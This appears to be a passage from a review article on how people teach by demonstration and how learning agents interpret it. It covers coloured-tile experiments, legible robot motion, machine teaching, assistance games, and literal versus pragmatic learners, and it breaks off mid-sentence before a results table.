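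The second experiment was about reward functions. Another 58 people crossed a grid to a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles were worth 0. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. Everyone first practised finding out which colours were safe and using that knowledge on a new grid. They then played one round with each reward function, knowing which colours were safe. Everyone played for points, but half also expected another person to watch them and then cross a different grid.

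This task gives the tutor more to show. An efficient path may cross only white tiles and so not reveal whether orange ones are safe. The model predicts that a tutor who is showing will go out of the way to step on safe colours, and may even walk back and forth over them. Suppose a learner thinks that a tutor would step onto an orange tile unnecessarily with probability 0.1 if it were safe and 0.02 if it were dangerous. One such step multiplies the learner's odds that orange is safe by 5, and three multiply them by 125.

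People behaved as the model predicted. Those showing the task visited a wider variety of safe colours and spent more of their moves on coloured tiles (87 per cent against 82, counting from the first coloured tile). They also revisited tiles more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. Both groups earned about the same number of points. A model of showing fitted the showing group's paths better than a model of doing that allowed any amount of randomness, so random wandering would not explain the difference.

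Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL, which finds the reward weights that make the demonstrated actions most probable. The algorithm assumes that the tutor is only doing the task, but the weights it inferred were still closer to the true ones when people had been showing rather than just doing the task. The same was true of paths generated by the two models. They report this comparison as a chart of average distances, without a statistical test.

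They also helped the algorithm by preventing it from assigning a positive reward to any tile except the goal. Without this limit, it might well have concluded from the loops that the tutor liked orange tiles. The result shows that a pedagogical demonstration can help a learner that doesn't expect one, but it doesn't show how often such a learner would mistake teaching for the tutor's preference.

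### Do observers learn more?

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, present the tile experiment again as Experiment 1a, with the same tiles, payments and numbers of people as in 2016. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, say they also use the 2016 demonstrations. The three papers therefore provide only one set of evidence about how people demonstrate on coloured tiles.

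The later papers do improve the model. In the original formula for showing, the tutor cares only about what the learner will conclude, and a detour through dangerous tiles would cost nothing. The 2018 version adds the two aims together, so that the tutor plans to maximise

R(s, a, s′) + κ[b′ − b],

where b and b′ are the probabilities that the learner gives to the true reward function before and after the step, and κ is how much the tutor wants to teach. Suppose a detour costs 2 points and raises the learner's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. With κ = 10, the gain in belief is worth 4 points and the tutor makes the detour. With κ = 4, it is worth only 1.6 and the tutor does not. This model can also explain why people repeat a movement and then stop, because each repetition changes the learner's mind less than the last.

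In *Communication in Action*, a model of a tutor who considers the learner's beliefs when planning fit the paths of people who were showing the task much better than a model of a tutor who plans only to earn points. For people who were just doing the task, the first model's extra parameters did not significantly improve the fit.

Experiment 1b tested whether people learn more from these demonstrations. New observers watched the 464 recordings, eight from each of the 58 tutors. Each observer saw one recording, judged whether each of the three colours was safe, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They gained or lost 5 cents for each answer. Half of them also read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. Two observers judged each recording under each instruction. The observers' instructions did not depend on the tutor's, so some observers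 read that a tutor was teaching when that tutor had only been playing for points.

| | Odds of a correct answer | Confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor was showing | × 1.5 | + 3.3 |
| The observer read that the tutor was showing | × 1.14 | + 3.6 |

Both papers describe the figures in the first column as 1.5-fold and 1.14-fold increases in accuracy, but the figures come from a logistic regression, so they apply to the odds of being right. For an observer who would otherwise be right 70 per cent of the time, showing raises accuracy to about 78 per cent and the instruction raises it to about 73 per cent. The effect of showing is clearly statistically significant, while the effect of the instruction only just reaches significance. In a further experiment, about how tiles work rather than what they are worth, the instruction had no detectable effect on accuracy.

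So most of the benefit came from what the tutor did, whether or not the observer knew why. The instruction raised people's confidence about as much as a better demonstration did, but it improved their answers much less. The next section covers how a learner could make better use of knowing that the tutor means to teach.

### Legible motion and legible plans

Roboticists have studied the same problem with the roles reversed, where a robot has to make its goal clear to a person working beside it. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties that people tend to confuse. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

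The two can conflict. Suppose a robot's hand starts 10 units from a green object and 10 from a red one, and the objects are about 4 units apart. The predictable motion is a straight line to the green object. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that the observer judges each goal G by how inefficient the motion so far would be for reaching it:

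P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(G) exp(−[C + V_G(now) − V_G(start)]),

where C is the cost of the motion so far and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given position. If cost is distance, a straight move of 4 units leaves the hand 6 from the green object and about 6.5 from the red one. The move has wasted nothing if the goal is green and 0.5 if it is red, so the probability of green is only 0.62. If the hand swings outwards for the same distance, away from the red object, it may end up 7 from green and 8.4 from red. Now it has wasted 1 unit for green and 2.4 for red, and the probability of green is 0.80. The hand has taken a worse route to make its destination clearer.

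A motion's legibility score is the average probability that an observer assigns to the true goal as the motion unfolds, with earlier moments weighted more. Ho and colleagues' original model differs mainly in scoring a trajectory only once it is complete. Early evidence matters more to a person working beside a robot, who needs to know which object to leave alone, than to a pupil, who can usually wait until the end of the lesson.

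Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Legible motion scored 6.75 and predictable motion 5.73 on a measure that combined speed and correctness, on which random guessing would have scored 2.5. The difference between the two kinds of motion was statistically significant but small compared with the variation between viewers.

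Other viewers rated how well each motion matched what they had expected. The straighter path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for the robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought the robot would reach, they got five different answers. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The observers' idea of an efficient movement differed from the formula's. The same kind of mismatch misleads a learner that has the wrong model of its tutor.

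The formula also fails when a robot exaggerates too much. With two goals, the computed legibility can keep rising as the path bends further outwards, while real observers begin to suspect that the robot has broken down or has a different goal. The formula leaves out these possibilities because it covers only the listed goals. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore limit how inefficient the motion can be. In their user studies, exaggeration within such a limit made the goal clearer, but exaggeration beyond it made people significantly less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

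In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström apply the idea to sequences of actions such as deliveries. Their method uses a classical planner to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the goal. For each plan, it simulates an observer who updates the probability of each goal after every step, and averages how close the observer comes to identifying the true goal. It then subtracts γ times the plan's length and picks the plan with the highest result. They tested the method on ten problems in each of nine domains. The table shows the results for four domains, as multiples of the values for the optimal plan.

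| Domain | Legibility, γ = 0 | Length, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Network intrusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In some domains a slightly longer plan is much clearer, but in others the extra length doesn't help. Without a penalty for length, the method adds loops that repeatedly hint at the goal, and a plan for stacking blocks becomes six times as long as it needs to be. People on the coloured tiles looped too, but much less. Persiani and Hellström did not test their plans on human observers, who might well find a robot that repeats itself this often confusing.

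### Choosing which demonstrations to give

A tutor can also teach by acting normally but choosing which situations to demonstrate in. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) and *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) present algorithms that pick the most informative demonstrations for an IRL learner.

Suppose crossing the orange tile carries a penalty of 6, each step carries a penalty of 1, and the learner assumes the tutor is optimal. On a map where the detour adds 2 steps, the tutor takes the detour, and the learner infers that the tile's penalty is at least 2. On a map where the detour adds 5 steps, the tutor still takes it, so the penalty is at least 5, which makes the first demonstration redundant. On a map where the detour adds 7 steps, the tutor crosses the tile, so the penalty is at most 7. The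 two well-chosen demonstrations, on the second and third maps, narrow the penalty to between 5 and 7, while a hundred demonstrations on the first map would show only that it is at least 2.

With many features, every choice the tutor makes gives the learner an inequality of this kind, as in Ng and Russell's method. Brown and Niekum look for the smallest set of demonstrations whose inequalities imply all the rest. Finding that set exactly is hard, so their algorithm repeatedly adds the demonstration that supplies the most missing inequalities.

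Each of these demonstrations is an optimal way to do the task, so the learner is right to assume that the tutor acts optimally, and no loops or detours can mislead it. However, the algorithm needs to know the true reward function and how the learner makes inferences, and it needs enough different situations to choose from. People in the tile experiment had only one map for each reward function, so they could make their demonstrations more informative only by changing the path.

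### How far do the grid experiments generalise?

The tile experiment made teaching unusually easy. The tutors had just practised the learner's task eight times, so they knew all eight possibilities and exactly what an observer would be unsure about. Walking over an extra safe tile carried no penalty, which is probably why people who were showing earned as much as the others. By contrast, a cook who repeats a step uses up time and ingredients, and an expert may have forgotten what a beginner finds puzzling. Tutors outside the experiment may therefore show less than these did, or show the wrong things.

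Tutors can normally speak, point, slow down and check whether the observer has understood, but the grid allowed none of this. *Communication in Action* describes how people teaching someone to tie shoelaces move slowly, make large movements, and pause and repeat themselves at the steps that matter. It also cites a 2002 study which found that mothers change their movements when they demonstrate things to infants. A path across tiles can include repetition but not most of these other changes, so in this respect the experiments may underestimate how much people adapt. The 2018 model also simplifies teaching by assuming that the tutor always knows what the observer believes, when in practice a tutor has to guess or ask.

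Students chose corners in the rectangle game, and *Pedagogical learning* (2017) found a similar departure from random choice in a more realistic task. People taught regular expressions (patterns for searching text) by giving strings that did or did not match. Their helpful examples came in clusters, with each example depending on the ones before it. A learning algorithm that treats examples as independent draws would miss this structure, but the paper shows that an existing algorithm can use it.

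Tutor and observer also saw the same grid in the same colours. *Show or Tell?* (2020) tested teaching when teacher and learner perceive things differently. The mismatch harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey subtle information. This is encouraging for teaching robots by demonstration, since their sensors differ from human eyes, but only when the lesson is simple enough to show.

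The experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. People who mean to teach choose more informative behaviour than people who are only doing the task, and observers learn more from it. The factor of 1.5 was measured with one set of 58 tutors, on one grid with three colours. The benefit could be larger or smaller for a robot learning in someone's kitchen, and the robot could also mistake a person's habits for teaching, or teaching for habit.

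## How should a learner interpret a demonstration meant to teach?

Observers in the coloured-tile experiment gave only slightly better answers when they read that the tutor was trying to teach them. In principle, knowing this can help a learner much more. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) imagine a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and must learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere crosses it half the time, but a person who is teaching always crosses it to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

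Suppose the robot considers both possibilities equally likely before it sees the person take the pavement. A *literal learner* assumes that the tutor is only doing the task, so it calculates a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, that the grass is off limits. A *pragmatic learner* considers that the tutor may be trying to teach. If it is sure of this, it concludes that the grass is certainly off limits, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if walking on it were allowed. The term "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where pragmatics is the study of how listeners use context to work out what a speaker means.

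### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching and learning as a game between a person and a robot with a shared reward function. Researchers now often call this an *assistance game*. The person knows the reward function, which depends on a parameter θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over θ. At each step, both see the state, act, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the robot's. The robot always aims to maximise the person's reward. For example, if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

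Although the rules don't require teaching or learning, the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, because the robot is more useful when it knows θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A person first makes two items, and a robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A person who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item is worth more, and would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

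Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. If the person makes two staples, a robot that assumes the person is ignoring it infers only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1, even though the robot's estimate is slightly wrong. By the same calculation, the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

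A person can do better by teaching than by acting optimally in isolation, even when the robot expects the person to act optimally in isolation. The gain is large in this example because the robot makes far more items than the person. If the robot made only one or two items, the person would have less reason to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a grid. A simulated tutor steered for the first half of each run, and then the robot started from a random cell and acted alone. A tutor who only maximised reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive tutor chose the trajectory τ that maximised

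φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) stands for the trajectory's feature totals, φ_θ for the totals the robot would expect from someone with reward weights θ, and η for the importance of teaching. In one example, this tutor visited both of the areas with high rewards. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward after instructive demonstrations. It used ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, so it was a literal learner and all the improvement came from the tutor.

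The instructive tutor did best when the robot assumed the tutor was moderately reliable. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it assumes the tutor acts randomly, and it can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path if it assumes the tutor is perfect.

Solving the game means finding the best pair of policies. This is usually extremely hard when two players have different information, but here the only difference is that the person knows θ and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that specifies an action for every possible θ. The coordinator's problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden. The robot can therefore act optimally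 by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

The coordinator doesn't exist in practice, and real users won't agree on a set of rules with their robot in advance. The shared reward also requires a single tutor, or several who agree. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that when people want different things and the robot looks for a compromise, a tutor can sometimes gain by giving a demonstration that misrepresents their own preferences.

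### The pragmatic-pedagogic solution

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solved the game for a person who makes mistakes. Let b be the robot's probabilities for θ, and let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) be the return that the pair can expect. The person is Boltzmann-rational and chooses a_H with probability

π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(βQ(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)),

and the robot updates its probabilities by

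b′(θ) ∝ π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) b(θ).

The equations are circular because Q depends on what the robot will infer from the action, and that inference depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues start at the last step and work backwards, looking at each step for a way of acting and a way of interpreting that are consistent with each other. They adapted this idea from Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching. The teacher in that model wants the learner to believe the right thing, whereas the person here wants a good result and teaches only as far as that helps.

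In one cooking example, a person wants soup but the robot initially thinks they want salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread, and only the salad needs spinach. The person can chop and slice, but only the robot can toast bread or purée tomatoes. On the second turn, the person does nothing. A pragmatic robot infers that they want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach. A literal robot sees the same behavior but assumes the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out that they want soup.

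Fisac and colleagues then computed how often the pair would cook the right dish out of four.

| Simulated person | Person ignores the robot's uncertainty, robot is literal (%) | Person teaches, robot is pragmatic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24 | 29 |
| β = 2.5 | 38 | 70 |
| β = 5 | 46 | 97 |
| Perfectly rational | 71 | 100 |

Both the person's behaviour and the robot's interpretation differ between the conditions in the table, so the results don't show how much each contributes. The simulated person also behaves exactly as the robot assumes.

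Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made such games much faster to solve. The coordinator has to consider every rule it could give the person. With two ingredients, the person can prepare either one or do nothing. If there are six possible recipes, a rule picks one of these three actions for each recipe, so there are 3⁶ = 729 rules. Pairing each rule with each of the robot's three actions gives 2,187 options at every step. Malik and colleagues noticed that a planner working backwards already has the robot's response to each thing the person might do, so it can calculate the person's best action for each recipe directly. It then only has to compare the robot's three actions.

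With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The new method gives the same optimal solution, and it also works for people who make mistakes if the robot knows how their choices depend on the expected returns.

The optimal solutions include some behaviour that would make no sense for a person working alone. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich, which needs bread and meat, or a soup, which needs bread, meat and tomatoes. A person who ignores the robot's uncertainty might start with bread for either meal. In the optimal solution, the person starts with tomatoes for soup and does nothing for a sandwich. Waiting wastes a turn, but the robot can infer from it which meal to make. With this solution the pair always made the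 right meal, whereas a literal robot paired with a person who ignored its uncertainty failed up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues also varied how the simulated person behaved and what the robot assumed. When the person chose actions to inform the robot, the pair succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, even if the person made random errors. When the person didn't try to inform the robot, the pair succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if the person was rational and about 40 per cent if the person was error-prone. A small pilot study with real people was encouraging, but the researchers call it very preliminary.

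A game can also have more than one solution. Fisac and colleagues describe a person with a blue button and a red button who wants a robot to fetch a blue or a red object. Pressing the blue button for the blue object works, but so does pressing it for the red object, as long as the person and the robot both expect it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, and a robot may have to learn which convention that is.

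In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who start with no convention and play many rounds. They give a learning algorithm for each player. In the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The person's algorithm rarely changes its policy, which gives the assistant time to adapt. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. The guarantee requires the person to follow the algorithm too, so it is better evidence of how hard coordination is than of how well real users would do.

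A learner that only watches can also be pragmatic. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum also propose a learner that looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are both optimal and informative. For each candidate, it compares the demonstrations with the best ones for teaching that reward function. Suppose a tutor chooses a map where avoiding the orange tile adds 5 steps, and takes the detour. A literal learner infers that the tile's penalty is at least 5, and considers 6 and 20 equally plausible. A learner that knows the tutor picked the map to be informative favours 6, because a tutor with a penalty of 20 would have picked a map with a longer detour.

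### Teaching a robot arm to arrange blocks

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tried a simpler approach where neither agent reasons about the other. Their tutor and learner were simulated robot arms with three coloured blocks and 35 goals, including stacks and pyramids. Each goal specified which blocks should be close together and which should be on top of others. The problem was the ambiguity described earlier, where moving the blue block next to the green one may also bring it close to the red one.

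Each agent infers goals using its own policy, as described earlier. In the first of two training phases, the tutor practises until it can reach all the goals. A *naive* tutor is rewarded only for arranging the blocks correctly. A *pedagogical* tutor gets an extra reward of 1 whenever it reaches its goal and can infer that goal from its own movement. This encourages it to move in ways that would be unlikely if it had a different goal.

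In the second phase, the two agents repeat these steps:

1. The tutor picks a goal that the learner has already reached at least once, perhaps by accident, and demonstrates it.
2. The learner infers the goal, and the tutor tells it whether it is right.
3. If it is right, the learner stores the demonstration.
4. The learner tries to reach the inferred goal itself and stores the attempt.
5. Reinforcement learning improves the learner's policy, using stored demonstrations and attempts in equal parts.

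Unlike the literal learner, the pragmatic learner gets an extra reward of 1 in step 4 if it reaches the inferred goal and can infer that goal from its own attempt.

The first phase worked as intended. The pedagogical tutor could infer its own goal from 95.6 per cent of its movements, compared with 83.4 per cent for the naive tutor. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also tested 500 situations in which one arrangement could satisfy two goals. The naive tutor produced the same result for both goals 64 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the pedagogical tutor. For example, the naive tutor moved the blue block to the red one both for "blue close to red" and for "all three close together". The pedagogical tutor moved the red block to the blue one for the first goal, leaving the green block behind.

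The table shows how often the learner inferred the right goal from a demonstration and how often it reached a goal it was given, averaged over five runs.

| Tutor and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal: inferred / reached (%) | 500: inferred / reached (%) | 1,000: inferred / reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9 / 50.2 | 68.9 / 90.6 | 75.3 / 93.3 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3 / 84.8 | 76.3 / 95.5 | 76.0 / 96.6 |
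| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6 / 62.7 | 78.8 / 91.5 | 80.0 / 94.5 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2 / 89.4 | 82.2 / 96.8 | 84.7 / 97.1 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the two extra rewards together raised the accuracy of goal inference from 30.9 to 69.2 per cent and the success rate for reaching goals from 50.2 to 89.4 per cent. The learner's extra reward contributed more than the tutor's. With 1,000 demonstrations, the tutor's reward contributed more, adding almost five points to goal inference on its own, while the learner's added less than one. More demonstrations can make up for a learner's lack of skill, but they do less to resolve the ambiguity in a naive tutor's movements.

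No combination of tutor and learner mastered all the goals with fewer than 100 demonstrations per goal. That amounts to 3,500 demonstrations in total, far more than a person would want to give. However, a pragmatic learner with a pedagogical tutor needed about half as much training as a learner with no tutor to reach 90 per cent of goals.

This study uses "pragmatic" in an unusual sense. The learner trains on its own trajectories until its movements for different goals are easier to tell apart, which makes its policy better for inferring other agents' goals. It doesn't reason about why the tutor chose a particular movement. This training explains why the extra reward helped so much with a naive tutor, who wasn't trying to teach.

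A learner in *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) comes closer to the usual meaning. The tutor picks coloured balls, of which purple is the most common colour. If the tutor's choices are unusually unlikely for someone picking at random five times in a row, the learner concludes that the tutor is avoiding purple balls on purpose and that purple balls don't matter for any goal.

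Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also compared their method with a separate neural network trained to predict the goal from a demonstration. With 100 pedagogical demonstrations per goal, the network identified the right goal 46.2 per cent of the time, while the pragmatic learner's own policy did so 69.2 per cent of the time. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the figures were 82.0 and 84.7 per cent. The policy had an advantage because it also improved through the learner's own practice, while the network learned only from the demonstrations. But the network could handle an unlimited number of goals, whereas the learner's method has to evaluate each goal in turn.

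How the learner trains on demonstrations also affects how well it infers goals. Adding behavioural cloning reduced goal inference accuracy to 2.3 per cent, although the learner could still reach about half the goals. The learner infers goals from the policy's action probabilities, which cloning changes.

The two arms had the same body, actions and list of goals, so the learner had no correspondence problem to solve. The tutor also told the learner whether each inference was right. This feedback belongs to the social channel, and a person would soon tire of giving it, but without it the learner would store demonstrations under the wrong goals. Neither agent had a model of the other, so the tutor couldn't adapt to what this learner found confusing, and the learner couldn't allow for the tutor's habits.

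### When the tutor is not teaching as assumed

A pragmatic learner draws stronger conclusions than a literal one, so it makes a worse error when it wrongly assumes the tutor is teaching. In the grass example, suppose the grass is fine to walk on and the person takes the pavement without any thought of teaching. The literal robot concludes that the grass is probably off limits but remains open to evidence, while the pragmatic robot becomes certain of the wrong answer. Taking a teacher's demonstration literally is a milder mistake. If a teacher keeps to the pavement because the grass is off limits, a literal robot still leans towards the right answer, but with less confidence than it could have had.

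Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Write H₀ for a person who only does the task and R₀ for the literal robot, which responds to that person as well as possible. H₁ is a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ is the pragmatic robot, which responds to H₁ as well as possible. If U is the shared payoff, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

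Each step in the ranking follows from a definition. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with that person. H₁ is the best response to R₀, so R₀ does at least as well with H₁ as with H₀. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with H₀. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. This doesn't settle which robot to build, because the pragmatic robot still ranks first when the person is teaching.

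To test this, Milli and Dragan used the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected on the coloured tiles. Both robots had to guess which of the eight reward functions was true. The pragmatic robot used the model of a tutor who values both points and the observer's beliefs, with settings that earlier work had chosen to match people's behaviour. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only playing for points than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, although the difference was not significant.

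In simulations where the tutor followed the teaching model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one, so real people must teach differently from the model. One explanation is that some of them hardly teach at all. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people playing for points, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated tutors with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pragmatic robot still did better, so people must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

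A better model of how people demonstrate does not necessarily make the learner's inferences more accurate. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which the tutor follows the teaching model at some steps and the literal model at others. It predicted the demonstrations far better than either model alone, but the pragmatic robot that used it was no more accurate. They point out that one model can be better than another at predicting behaviour but worse at inferring its cause.

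They illustrate this with nine observations of people who have objective A or B. Six of the actions reveal the objective. The other three are the same ambiguous action, taken once under A and twice under B. The first model gives the ambiguous action a probability of 1/3 under both objectives, while the second gives it 1/3 under A and 2/3 under B. Given the true objectives, the nine actions are four times as probable under the first model as under the second. But if A and B are equally likely beforehand, the first model gives the true objective a probability of only 1/2 in each ambiguous case, for a joint probability of 1/8, or 0.125. The second model's joint probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.148.

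The example depends on a prior that doesn't match the data, in which B is twice as common as A. With the right prior, the first model would be better at both tasks. The eight reward functions on the tiles really were equally common, so a mismatched prior can't be why the better model failed to help there.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier for people to teach, which may mean simpler robots. Experiment 1b gives this some support, since most of the benefit came from better demonstrations and little came from the learner knowing that the demonstrations were meant to teach.

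### Learners that do not assume one kind of tutor

A learner can also treat the tutor's way of teaching as something to infer. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, give the robot a joint probability for what the tutor wants, θ, and how the tutor teaches, φ. After an action u in state x, the robot updates both:

b′(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) π(u | x, θ, φ).

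In the grass example, suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the person teaching and just walking. If the grass is fine, the person takes the pavement with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After seeing the person take the pavement, the robot raises its probability that the grass is off limits to 1/1.25 = 0.8, which is between the literal and pragmatic answers. If the person crosses the grass the next day, the robot learns that the grass is fine and that the person wasn't teaching, since a teacher would have crossed it the first time. It can then interpret that person's later behaviour literally.

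Losey and O'Malley tested the idea on a robot that sorts screws into short and long. A person points to one short screw at a time, either choosing at random or favouring the longest ones that still count as short. With 100,000 simulated users, a robot that inferred each user's strategy made fewer errors than one that always assumed the same strategy. Its error rate eventually matched that of a robot given each user's strategy, even when it started with wrong estimates of how common each strategy was.

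In a larger simulation on 8 × 8 grids, tutors favoured cells with high or low immediate rewards to varying degrees. The robot that inferred this tendency again lost less reward than the others, including when some of the tutor's actions were random. But the other robots assumed the most extreme tendency in one direction or the other. Losey and O'Malley didn't include the ordinary Boltzmann-rational assumption, which lies between those extremes and would have been a harder test. They also note that the robot can still make mistakes if the tutor's real strategy isn't among those it considers, which seems to have happened with the people in the coloured-tile experiment.

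Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, learn a model of how people behave, so they don't have to choose between assuming a literal tutor and a pedagogical one. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a game based on Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer possible goals. They first train a model to imitate human players, then train the assistant to respond to that model as well as possible. One neural network predicts the player's next actions and the rewards, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

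On houses not used in training, the simulated player working alone completed 71 per cent of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the assistant, the pair completed 80 per cent and the player placed or broke 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help, and rated it almost as helpful as a human expert. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

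If real players do some teaching, a model that imitates them will reproduce roughly the right amount of it. However, Laidlaw and colleagues assume for simplicity that a player's actions depend only on the goal and the current state of the game, so their model can't represent a player who changes tactics because the assistant seems to have misunderstood.

### Resolving the goal in one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answered Milli and Dragan more directly in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), where "corrigible" means that people can correct the robot. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds better to a person's signals whether or not its model is accurate, and that this gives people more control over the result.

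In their example, a person and a robot build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and each player adds one more, with the person going first. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A person who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side, while a person who wants the tall one can start with either position. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b, a literal robot that sees a block go to the side raises it to

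b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

With b = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. The person has no better option, because starting on top would rule out the wide shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it, however carefully they act.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, breaks this deadlock with a short chain of reasoning:

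1. Work out what a person would do alone.
2. Work out how a literal robot would respond to each of those actions, with occasional errors.
3. Work out which action a person with each goal would choose if they expected that response.
4. Interpret the person's actual move as that choice.

A person who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start on top, because that move makes the goal unambiguous to the literal robot, which is then less likely to make an error. A person who wants the wide shape still has to start at the side. Each goal therefore has its own first move, and a robot that follows this reasoning can tell from that move alone which shape the person wants.

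One round of this reasoning provably solves the whole game if each goal has its own signal and sending a signal never reduces the person's reward. The method checks both conditions and reports when they fail. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions available to each player, so it avoids the planning that makes most assistance games slow to solve. The office-supplies game fails the second condition because a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up some reward to send the right signal.

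The result also assumes that the person always picks the better action, even when it is only slightly better. For b = 0.2 and a literal robot with a β of 1 in step 2, someone who wants the tall shape prefers starting on top by only 0.44, on a scale where each correctly placed block is worth 1. If the person also has a β of 1, seeing a block go to the side raises the probability of the wide shape to only 0.31, and the robot still builds the tall one. If the person has a β of 5, the probability rises to 0.71. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only on this simulated example, so it is unclear whether real people would make such fine distinctions.

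Their example also shows what is at stake in the disagreement with Milli and Dragan. Suppose people want the wide shape 20 per cent of the time, as the robot expects, and nobody makes random errors. The chances of building the right shape are then:

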